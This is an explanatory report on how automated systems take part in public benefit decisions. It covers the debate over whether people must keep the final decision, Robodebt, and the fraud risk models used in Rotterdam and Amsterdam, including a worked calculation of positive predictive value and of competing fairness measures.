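# Human control and accountability when automated systems decide access to public benefits

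## How automated systems take part in benefit decisions

Public benefits are payments and services that governments owe to people who meet conditions set out in law, such as income support, unemployment insurance, child benefit, food aid, health coverage, and care at home. An agency has to decide whether each person meets the conditions, how much they receive, and when to stop a payment or ask for money back. Since the 1960s, large agencies have used software for a growing share of this work. Sometimes the software only reads a scanned form, and sometimes it decides the case without any employee seeing it.

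An automated decision system is any software that makes, recommends or shapes a decision about a person, whether it applies fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. The claimant is the person who applies for or receives the benefit. The caseworker is the agency employee who handles the claim, whatever the local job title.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Ana, an invented claimant, has two children, lost a warehouse job last month and still cleans offices six hours a week. She applies for a means-tested income supplement, which depends on what her household earns and owns. Her claim combines practices from different agencies, since no single agency works in exactly this way.

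A chatbot may answer an applicant's questions as they fill in an online form. *AI and the Future of Social Protection in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2025) lists ten member countries that use chatbots in social services. When the applicant uploads documents such as a tenancy agreement or bank statements, software can convert the images to text and sort them. Kela, Finland's social security institution, put more than 16 million attachments through such a platform in 2024, according to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, but the platform takes no part in deciding who qualifies. Caseworkers help people who cannot manage the form and read documents the software could not classify. Some schemes require almost no application. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the record goes to the child benefit agency, whose system prepares a claim for the parents to check (Zouridis, van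 Eck and Bovens, *Automated Discretion*, 2020).

Identity and income checks come next. Software compares Ana's household with the population register and her declared earnings with tax records. If there is a mismatch, a caseworker asks for a payslip or visits the home. Many errors arise at this stage. Frota (2026) writes in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* that Serbia's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, often because of outdated or misclassified data. The registry counted cars that their owners had sold for scrap long before, and in one case it counted a funeral donation as income. It also cut back the field visits that might have allowed social workers to correct the records.

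Deciding whether Ana is eligible takes both arithmetic and judgement. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of US unemployment insurance, where an adjudicator mainly has to establish whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they left the job through no fault of their own. A program can compute the first from wage records, but the second may depend on two conflicting accounts of one conversation. The software might decide Ana's case, propose a decision for a caseworker to approve, or pass the file to a caseworker undecided. In Dutch child benefit, the computer decided 77% of applications in 2014. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the family had ties abroad and the database held too little information about them.

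A formula usually determines the benefit amount. A caseworker may first have to establish a fact used in the formula, such as whether a former partner still belongs to the household, but the software can then recalculate the amount for years without a caseworker. Dutch child benefit, for example, changes when a child turns 6 and again at 12, and parents see the decision behind the change only if they ask for it.

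Before or after the first payment, another program may compare Ana's file with patterns of past error or fraud and flag it for a caseworker to check. A flag does not mean that anything is wrong. Software also uses standard paragraphs to assemble the letter telling Ana the result, and sends the payment instruction to the bank. A caseworker may read the letter before it goes out, but in highly automated schemes nobody does.

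Eight months later, tax records list higher earnings than Ana declared. Software can calculate an overpayment, send her a demand and deduct instalments from her future payments. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at this step. A demand for repayment is an adverse decision, just like refusing benefits, reducing them or stopping them. A caseworker would ask whether the record or Ana is right, and whether she can afford to repay.

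If Ana appeals, a new decision-maker in a merits review considers her case afresh and can replace the decision. Software may group similar appeals or find the relevant documents, but often no person looks at a case until the appeal. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) report in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that after 1986, a person at the Dutch student grants agency saw an application only if there was a formal objection.

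Martin and colleagues rank uses of automation in benefit decisions by their probable influence on the outcome. Reading scanned text ranks near the bottom, flagging claims and drafting preliminary decisions rank much higher, and full adjudication by machine ranks at the top. This ordering is sensible, but how much a small tool matters depends on what happens after it is used. For example, a misread payslip changes a claimant's payment if nobody checks the figure.

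### Coded rules, statistical models and language models

In a system of coded rules, a person has written out every instruction, such as to pay a set amount if household income is below a certain limit and a child lives at the address. The same inputs always give the same result, and anyone with access to the code can trace how. These systems typically fail because a rule misstates the law, omits an exception or runs on wrong data, and the error affects everyone in the same position at once. The Dutch student grants agency coded the rules on travel expenses according to its own reading of the statute, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

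Statistical models estimate something unknown from patterns in past cases. Some are simple enough to inspect, such as the proxy means test, which uses a regression formula to estimate how poor a household is from traits that officials can observe. The test is common in poorer countries where few people have recorded incomes. Frota cites research that found exclusion errors, the share of intended recipients whom the test misses, above 70% in some cases. Machine learning models find patterns automatically, and studies in Togo and Indonesia found them more accurate than the older tests, but their logic exists only as numerical weights that no person wrote. A statistical model will be wrong about some individuals even when it works as intended. It can also reproduce bias in the historical cases, and its accuracy tends to decay as the population or the economy changes, a problem known as data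 drift.

Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. An agency can use one to summarise a medical report, draft a letter or answer a claimant's question. The model can misstate a rule or leave the decisive fact out of a summary, and the reader cannot detect the error from the tone. The US Department of Health and Human Services listed 272 uses of AI for 2024, 133 of them in back-office work that includes summarising and drafting. The OECD reports these figures but gives no error rates for language models in benefits work, so it is harder to judge how reliable they are there than how widely they are used.

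The label "AI" does not distinguish between these kinds of system. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, observes that people now apply it to quite simple automation, and the OECD counts as AI a Catalan program that applies fixed eligibility rules. The Canada Revenue Agency's existing chatbot contains no language model and can only pick from stored answers. Frota argues that claimants need to challenge each kind of system differently. They can ask for the formula behind a coded rule and dispute its legality, while the useful questions about a trained model concern its error rates and bias in its training data.

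Zajko also gives a rough account of where each kind is used. Simple rules suit eligibility screening because the law already defines the test, while machine learning suits the search for hidden signs of fraud, which no statute specifies.

### From judging cases to designing systems

Before computers, the person who mattered most to a claimant was the official across the desk. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), the classic account of such officials, describes street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, such as welfare workers, teachers, police officers and judges. Legislators set benefit levels and categories, but rules cannot cover every household's circumstances, and staff never have enough time to treat each household individually, so officials invent routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these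 routines together become the policy that the public actually receives. He acknowledged that the result at its worst included favouritism and stereotyping, but he thought society was not ready to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats".

Bovens and Zouridis traced how Dutch agencies automated much of their decision-making within a generation. Student grants officers had once known their applicants and telephoned to ask how their studies were going. They could also be arbitrary: a woman might receive less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student needed no grant. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. To automate each step, it had to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s officers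 did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and a detailed statute of 1986 left most of them typing in forms. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, applicants entered their own data and the remaining staff built systems, managed production or answered queries and complaints.

Discretion had moved to the designers and legal specialists who decided, for all claimants at once, what a vague statutory term meant and which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis regard this work as close to legislation, but done without a legislature's scrutiny. They also warn of digital rigidity, using traffic fines as an example. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the automated system.

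Automation removed officials' prejudices from routine cases. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. Most errors in that research arose where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. This was an early example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite signs that it is wrong. Partial automation may therefore be worse than either full automation or none, and adding a person to a flawed system may not fix it.

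Zouridis and colleagues report that some caseworkers keep some control by choosing how to enter the facts, which hides their discretion. They also describe chains of agencies that pass data along. In the Netherlands, employers' payroll software feeds the tax authority, the tax authority determines a citizen's official income, and other agencies use that figure for means-tested benefits. An error at the start of the chain can reach a claimant through an agency that did not make it and may be unable to correct it.

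### Why agencies automate

Backlogs are the most visible reason for automating benefit decisions. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, US states paid 97% of new unemployment claims on time. Martin and colleagues note that the rate fell below 60% when applications surged. Human decisions are also often poor. In 2022, nearly half of the refusals in SNAP, the US food aid programme, rested on a wrong decision by a person or lacked proper notice. That figure combines wrong outcomes with defective procedure, but it means that automated systems can't be compared with officials who make no mistakes.

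Staff shortages and cost also encourage agencies to automate. Germany's federal government backs AI in public administration partly because labour and social security offices lack workers. Kela estimates that its document platform saved 38 person-years in 2024. The German Federal Employment Agency says a tool that sorts job advertisements cut the time spent on each one, previously over ten minutes, by more than 60%. These are the agencies' own estimates, and they measure labour saved, not whether decisions were correct.

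Another motive for automation is consistency. A law on energy poverty obliges suppliers to keep a minimum supply running for vulnerable customers who cannot pay, but Catalan municipalities used to apply it in different ways. A shared program now applies the same criteria across the region. It also gathers the household data that applicants once had to document themselves, a burden that helped keep more than half of eligible households from getting the protection.

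Agencies can also use linked records to control fraud. Zajko describes a Dutch system of the mid-2000s that compared a home's water consumption with the number of people who said they lived there. According to Zajko, suspicion of claimants long predates computers, and Frota adds that governments tend to automate during austerity, when they want to save money. An agency's motive shapes what it builds, so the Catalan program is designed to find people who qualify but might miss out, while the Dutch system was designed to find people who might be cheating.

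### Authority, override and accountability

Decision authority is the legal and practical power to settle a case, including the power to depart from the system's output. The legal power and the practical power do not always go together. In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows a benefit decision to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The computer's decision can be valid even if no officer has read the file. By contrast, Dutch grants officers in the early 1980s formally assessed every application but in practice pressed a button.

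A caseworker overrides the system by replacing its result in one case with a different decision. This helps that claimant but does not change the program, so the next person in the same position will face the same error unless somebody reports it.

A system has a human in the loop if a person must act before the automated result takes effect. With the German job-advertisement tool, for example, staff see the original advert beside the fields that the software has filled in, each with a confidence score, and they accept, change or reject each suggestion. The stakes are low and all the evidence is on the screen, which is rarely true of benefit decisions. Frota warns that a caseworker may be in the loop without the authority, time, information or incentive to disagree. Meaningful human control requires that the responsible person has the authority, information, time and skill to change the outcome.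 As one form of monitoring, Martin and colleagues favour a "human alongside the loop", where staff regularly check a random sample of results. Sampling can expose a faulty model, but it doesn't help a claimant whose case isn't in the sample.

Control of this kind operates before or during a decision, while accountability comes mostly afterwards. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor is the official or agency that has to answer, and the forum is the body it answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an ombudsman or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, an annulled decision or a ruined reputation. The consequences need only be possible, and another body may impose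 them, so an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency still counts as a forum if parliament can act on the findings.

By this definition, an agency that publishes its source code is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has questioned it or judged its answer. In Ana's case, a tribunal can replace the decision on her claim without asking who wrote the rule that produced it, and the designers then answer to no one outside the agency. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis proposed a forum where designers would be held accountable. Parliament would examine how agencies translate statutes into code, with help from the national audit office or a separate supervisor, and agencies would publish their decision trees so that citizens could contest them.

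## The argument that people must keep the final decision, and the case against it

If a program can settle a claim correctly in seconds, an agency needs a good reason to make the claimant wait for a caseworker. Sanders (2023), in *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, offers one to the people who run food aid, health coverage and similar services. At the time, Trooper Sanders headed Benefits Data Trust, a US non-profit that used data and technology to help people get benefits they were missing, and the essay welcomes AI for some tasks. It is advocacy and does not number its premises, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

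1. Faulty software can badly hurt the people an agency exists to help. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false suspicions of fraud, made unreasonable demands and cost lives.
2. AI does not think, so it cannot supply the judgement and common sense that officers used before Robodebt, when they contacted recipients to resolve discrepancies.
3. Some work is rote and low-risk, and agencies can cautiously give software more of it. Deciding who is eligible, or settling a dispute, affects people's rights, safety and well-being.
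4. Armed forces face a similar problem with weapons that can select and attack targets, and policy can require people to stay at the controls.
5. Agencies should therefore keep a human in the loop. In decisions on eligibility and disputes, AI may add to human expertise but not replace it.

Under this principle, caseworkers should help specify an AI product early on and stay involved for as long as the agency uses it, rather than only signing off at the end. Claimants should also have a say in the design. Benefits Data Trust consulted financial aid experts, college advisers and students in this way when it built Wyatt, a chatbot that guides students through the US financial aid form. The essay puts the main responsibility on leaders, who should treat AI as agency policy and not leave it to the technology department. Procurement staff will look to buy "algorithmic night sticks" if their leaders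 talk mostly about catching cheats.

The argument depends mostly on the distinction between rote tasks and eligibility decisions, which is hard to apply. Much eligibility work is rote. When a child turns six, a family may badly need the new rate of Dutch child benefit, but applying it takes no judgment. Clerical tasks can also decide a claim, as when software misreads a payslip. Pointing out that AI cannot think does not help the argument much, because a program can add up wages correctly without thinking, and a caseworker who thinks may still be rushed or prejudiced.

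### What the comparison with weapons supports

US weapons policy is a weaker precedent than the essay suggests. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a 2018 government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the phrase ambiguous when it revised the directive that year. According to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), there is also no agreement on which weapons count as autonomous. A benefits agency that copied the directive's wording could comply by installing an override button, even if staff had no time to use it.

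The two situations also differ in timing. An operator may have seconds to retake control of a weapon, while a benefits officer usually has days, so human control is easier to achieve in an agency. But waiting for a person to approve a strike normally spares the target, while waiting for a person to approve a first payment leaves the claimant without money. Requiring a person's approval before any action therefore protects someone about to lose a benefit but can harm someone who has yet to receive one.

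### Why a person should decide

A right to a human decision can mean several things. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the idea, examines a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of automation, and a ban on machines in certain decisions. People choose the data and write the code for every automated system, so its results always involve some human decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, therefore interprets the demand as a requirement that a person exercise judgement after the system has dealt with the particular case. He considers the possible justifications for such a right and finds none sufficient.

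One argument for keeping the final decision with people is based on public authority. Legislatures delegate power to agencies partly because officials can build up expertise that legislators lack, and the officials must follow procedures that expose their policies to the public. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that automation undermines this arrangement. Programmers change rules when they translate them into code, although nobody gave them authority to make policy and the public cannot see the changes. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) adds that an agency that gives up its expertise and flexibility weakens the case for its own existence, but it still favors using technology where it strengthens those qualities. This is a good argument for officials to understand and control the program's rules. It does not show that a caseworker must decide every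 claim, since a caseworker who approves results from a program that nobody in the agency understands restores very little public authority.

Another justification is that rules cannot foresee every household's circumstances. Citron uses the legal distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit, which fixes the outcome for given facts, and a standard, such as an instruction to drive reasonably, which leaves room to weigh them. Software applies rules, so automation suits questions where consistency matters more than discretion, and where officials' prejudices are a greater danger than too much trust in the computer. It does not suit a law under which an official "may" act, or one that lets people plead extenuating circumstances. In Florida, for example, caseworkers interviewed people by telephone to decide whether "hardship" justified extending their cash assistance beyond the time limit,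 then entered the answer into the automated system.

Citron's test is better than a division between high and low stakes, because officials can apply it by reading the statute. Binns (2022) supports it in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* with the idea of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, but that agencies have to reconcile it with consistency. Huq replies that after hundreds or thousands of cases, even a standard tends to develop into sub-rules, and a fresh human look will then rarely add anything. Lipsky saw the same tendency in officials' routines. But the rarity of unusual cases is not an objection, because legislators write hardship clauses for the cases that routines miss.

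Claimants also need someone who can listen and respond. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to look. Huq accepts that the story is troubling but gives several reasons not to build a right on it:

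- Reviewers may overturn correct results as well as wrong ones, and so add errors of their own.
- Wealth, knowledge and social class probably predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do.
- If the system lacks a relevant fact, it is better to improve the data for everyone, and correcting one case at a time may delay that repair.

On this view, it matters whether a flawed system classified Taylor, not whether it was wrong about her. That may be right for a forecast, which will always be wrong about some people. It is much less convincing for benefits, because a benefit statute normally entitles each person who meets its conditions, so someone wrongly refused still has a claim even if the overall error rate is low. Repairs can also be slow. Colorado's benefits system wrongly applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer. According to Citron,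 the programmers corrected the rule in March 2007, almost two years after a newspaper reported the problem. Until then, patients needed someone who could correct their individual cases.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Susienka argues that people facing a life-altering decision deserve a person who appreciates what it means for their life and takes responsibility for it, even if a machine would reach the same result. Susienka's examples include a prison sentence and a refusal to cover life-saving treatment. Huq doubts that officials show more respect than machines do. In a mass welfare system, the official may judge a claimant in a hurry or dislike them. Both accounts fit Dutch student grants officers before automation, who could be attentive to one applicant and arbitrary with the next. Susienka's argument is strongest for grave decisions that someone has time to consider,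 such as withdrawing care at home. It mainly concerns predictive and generative AI, so it applies less to the coded rules behind most eligibility decisions.

Finally, a person may be able to stop a coding error before it affects everyone in the same position, though Colorado's experience is discouraging. Citron reports that between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's system. Although the system only recommended results and caseworkers issued the final decisions, it produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

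The caseworkers had noticed that something was wrong and entered fictitious data to get correct results from the system. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. This helped some claimants, one file at a time, but the faulty rules still applied to everyone else. Formal authority over each decision was not enough without a quick way to get the code changed.

### The case for automation

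The opposing case begins with the poor quality of many human decisions, such as the faulty SNAP refusals of 2022. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made statistical predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding them. Huq also points to US federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

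These studies concern crime forecasts and choices of punishment, so they apply only partly to benefits. A caseworker who second-guesses a fraud risk score resembles the probation officer, but one who notices that the system has counted a scrapped car as an asset is correcting a factual error, and there is no reason to expect that to reduce accuracy. Huq also limits the argument to well-designed systems doing suitable work, which excludes decisions with an ethical component. Such systems should satisfy a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which requires at least sound training data and common industry standards. For a program of coded rules, the equivalent requirement would be that the rules match the law, and Colorado's did not.

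Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that human failings do not by themselves justify automation, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that a simple comparison of human and machine flaws leaves out. Their argument is fair when a caseworker has to judge hardship, but weak when the task is to total six months of payslips.

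Human decisions also take time, and a required human step can keep people from getting aid. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of call centres in SNAP, discusses litigation over applicants who lost food aid because they could not get the interview the agency required, although nobody had found them ineligible. The interview lets applicants explain themselves to a person, but when the agency cannot answer its telephones, the requirement shuts out people who qualify.

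Cary Coglianese adds in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, that some people wait years for an administrative ruling and then get perfunctory treatment. He suggests that much of the public may come to prefer automated decisions. The evidence comes from companies such as eBay, where customers who settle disputes through an automated tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. But benefit claimants, unlike eBay shoppers, can't go elsewhere if they dislike the automated system.

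Agencies sometimes try to speed up decisions while keeping a person formally in charge. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time an unemployment benefit ruling takes from three hours to five minutes. A tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a ruling, which a human referee signs or revises. If the referee disagrees with the tool, the department investigates. Referees presumably spent most of the three hours reading and reasoning, so it is doubtful how much of the decision they still make in five minutes.

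It is also easier for Dutch caseworkers who use a tool called Avola to agree with its recommendations than to depart from them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a participant from a civil society organisation observed that the public register lists caseworkers as having the final say but cannot show the conditions they work under. Caseworkers may be short of time, and they may have to justify any departure in writing to quality assurance staff.

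The benefits that people never claim may be the best argument for automation. A caseworker's review cannot help someone who never applied. Sanders puts the gap in access to US benefits at more than $80 billion, which weighs against a rule that people must make every eligibility decision. An agency that already holds the necessary records can find many of these people itself, as the Dutch agency does when it prepares a child benefit claim from a birth registration. The idea goes back at least to a 2006 report by Stan Dorn and Genevieve Kenney, cited by Citron, on automatically enrolling eligible children in public health insurance. Huq raises the possibility that an automated service could also spare claimants some of the stigma of asking for help.

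### Robodebt and the control of policy

Robodebt is the main example in Sanders's essay, which says that the Australian government "used AI", but the scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Whether software can think made no difference, because a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same false debts if told to treat the average as proof of earnings.

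Huq concedes that statistical evidence may be good enough for a prediction but is a poorer basis for holding someone responsible for a past event, which helps explain what was wrong with that proof. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, but a friend who walks past and sees it has evidence of another kind, because the friend would have noticed a different colour. An income average is like the owner's evidence, because it would be the same for an October fortnight whether a claimant earned all her income in the spring or worked steadily all year. The average gives an officer a reason to ask her for payslips, but it does not show that she misreported anything.

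People in authority chose to use the average anyway. The minister responsible for social services promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the government replaced a process in which officers had checked discrepancies by hand. People controlled the policy throughout, in that they decided which rule, data and standard of proof would apply to everybody. But the scheme removed human control of single cases, meaning the power to look at one person's file and reach a different result.

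Given this distinction, the example only partly supports the essay's conclusion. Officers who could still telephone people and ask for payslips would have stopped many false debts, so the loss of case control did harm. But officers instructed to accept the average would have stopped very few. The advice to leaders does concern policy, but it depends on leaders who want to follow it. It gives no court, parliament or auditor the power to stop a minister who has chosen an unlawful method.

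Officials can also lose control of policy without anyone intending it. A legal aid worker in Massachusetts told Citron that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Overriding a system's decisions cannot correct such a choice, because no claimant receives a decision under the abandoned policy.

The two kinds of control can still support each other. Susienka argues that people who apply a law to particular cases keep asking whether it is a good law. Caseworkers who see what a rule does to claimants are well placed to notice if it is wrong. An agency can learn from them if it counts their overrides and sends the reasons to whoever maintains the program. In Colorado, caseworkers put much of that knowledge into workarounds.

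### Granting automatically and refusing only by hand

A middle position would let software approve claims but leave every refusal to a person. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, states that the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The reason given is that some errors waste an aid organisation's trip, while others deprive a person of aid. The designers tested the model on a synthetic population, so they have committed to this rule but have not shown that it works. They also say that they do not regard human oversight as a guarantee.

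For benefits, this arrangement lets agencies pay straightforward claims quickly, enrol people who never apply, and save caseworkers' time for the decisions that hurt people most. It also resolves the problem with the weapons comparison, since claimants do not have to wait for a person's approval before a claim is granted.

Huq is also sceptical of a related scheme in which only people who lose can ask for a human decision, because undeserving claimants would appeal as well as deserving ones and reviewers could not reliably tell them apart. A wrong approval also has victims, because the money could have gone to someone in need. Sending every proposed refusal to a caseworker automatically would answer part of this objection, since claimants would need no money or knowledge to get a review. Wrong approvals would still be costly. Colorado's system gave food stamps to students who worked too few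 hours to qualify, and the federal government sought to recover more than $10 million from the state for wrongly issued food stamps.

Claimants may also end up paying for such errors. Suppose a system wrongly approves Ana's full supplement and the agency finds the mistake eight months later. If the agency demands the money back, the automatic approval has only delayed an adverse decision and made it worse, because she has already spent the money on rent. The middle position therefore has to cover repayment. At the least, a person should decide whether to make each demand, and there is a good case that the agency should bear the loss when it made the error and the claimant told the truth.

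It can also be hard to say what counts as a refusal. Citron describes Medicaid systems that handle payments to doctors and hospitals. If a provider claims for twelve services and state policy normally covers ten, the system pays for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justify the other two. This is formally an approval, as is a benefit set at too low a rate or for too short a period, so the rule should apply to any result that gives people less than they asked for.

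Some refusals never appear as decisions. In 2005, Florida's online application form had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Caseworkers could not overrule the form, because there was no other way to apply. A ranked queue can have the same effect. If an aid agency runs out of money halfway down the list, the households at the bottom receive nothing, even though the system never rejected them.

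The claimants who reach a caseworker will tend to be those whose circumstances are poorly captured in the records, such as people with irregular earnings or family abroad. They will wait while simpler claims are approved immediately, and the caseworker will open each file knowing that the system did not approve it. Binns warns that applying human judgement unevenly can itself create inequities. An agency can reduce the inequity here by setting a time limit for the human decision and making a provisional payment if it misses the limit. That would cost money and lead to some overpayments, but without it the people who most need a caseworker's judgement would be paid last.

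## How fraud and error flags shape decisions that people formally make

Checking every claim closely is expensive, though some agencies have tried; Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every welfare applicant until 2007. Most agencies choose which claims to check closely. For decades they relied on a caseworker's hunch, a neighbour's tip or a random draw, but many now use a risk model, which estimates from past cases how likely a claim is to contain fraud or error. When critics object, agencies usually reply that the model only flags claims and that staff make every decision. Staff may sign every decision letter, but the flag has effects before they sign.

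### From past investigations to a queue

A risk model learns from old cases that someone has labelled. Rotterdam used one from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. The labels did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so the model could not learn to distinguish them. The data also reflected how the city had selected people for investigation, including through anonymous tips and checks on particular groups. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Youth nevertheless raised a person's risk score more than any other trait.

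According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its training data, the model ran 315 pieces of information about each person through 500 decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree corrected for the mistakes of the trees before it, and the combined result was a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score, treated the top tenth as high risk, and investigated about 1,000 people a year.

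Fifty-four of the model's inputs came from caseworkers' impressions of a person, such as whether someone dressed suitably for a job application. The software turned any remark in the general comments field into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so a note that someone was eager to work had the same effect as a note that they were not. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes, and they did not know they were helping to decide who came under suspicion.

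An agency can flag as many of the highest-ranked cases as its staff can handle, or everyone above a fixed score. Either way, a lower cut-off catches more errors but also flags more people who have made none. The flagged files go into a queue for staff to check. In Rotterdam, a check could mean a request for bank statements or a home visit in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. If an agency flags Ana's new claim, it may ask for three months of bank statements and hold her first payment until someone has read them, even though her rent falls due in the meantime.

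### How many flags are right

Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of claims that contain an error, s is the share of erroneous claims that the model flags, and f is the share of correct claims that it flags. The numerator is the share of all claims that are flagged and contain an error, and the denominator is the share of all claims that are flagged.

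A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claims, of which 3% contain errors. Its model flags 70% of the erroneous claims (2,100 of 3,000) and 10% of the correct ones (9,700 of 97,000). It misses 900 erroneous claims, and only about 18% of the 11,800 claims it flags contain errors.

A file the model flags is about six times as likely to contain an error as a file picked at random, which has a 3% chance. The agency could truthfully advertise that improvement even though more than four in five of the people it flags have an accurate claim. Most flags are wrong because correct claims far outnumber erroneous ones. If a stricter threshold reduced s to 50% and f to 2%, the agency would have 1,500 right flags and 1,940 wrong ones. About 44% of its flags would then be right, but it would miss 1,500 errors instead of 900.

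The formula also explains why a model can do well in testing and badly in use. If half the test cases contain errors, as in a file of past investigations, 87.5% of the original model's flags are correct. On ordinary claims, where errors are rarer, only 18% of its flags are correct. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, but when the city investigated people at random, it found some irregularity in about 21% of cases.

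### What the tests of Rotterdam's model found

Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21% of cases, the model's rate would be about 32%, so roughly two in three people investigated because of their score would have broken no rule. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell reviewed the city's performance data and called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given the 50% improvement, but the improvement is small for a system that needed 315 facts about each person on welfare.

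Lighthouse Reports tested whether the model flagged some groups more than others. One test, for statistical parity, simply compares how often each group lands in the top tenth. Women may score higher than men, however, because they differ in age or income and not because of gender itself. For a controlled version, the newsroom made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored each person twice. It did the same for other traits:

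- With every language variable set to poor Dutch, people were 2.22 times as likely to be high risk as with good Dutch.
- Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a flag.
- A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get one as a profile of a single Dutch man.

These tests establish that scrutiny was unequal, but not whether it was inaccurate, because Rotterdam withheld the labels that would have shown which groups had broken rules more often. Even those labels would have depended partly on where investigators had looked. The city accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the model's variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

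### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam started work in 2019 on Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications, and tried to avoid these faults. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that let staff inspect its reasoning. The city limited the model to 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

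The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for different groups and compared several definitions of fairness. In the table below, TP means applications the model correctly flagged, FP means those it wrongly flagged, and TN means those it correctly did not flag.

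| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

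Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the first row multiplied by the second, so a group that the model flags often can carry more of that burden even when the flags on it are more accurate.

An agency generally cannot satisfy all these definitions at once. Suppose the invented agency's model catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims in each of two groups, but 3% of claims in one group contain errors and 6% in the other. By the PPV formula, 18% of flags are right in the first group and 31% in the second, even though the model's error rates are equal. While those rates stay equal, a useful model could close that gap only by never flagging a correct claim. Statistics cannot determine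 which inequality is acceptable, so someone has to choose.

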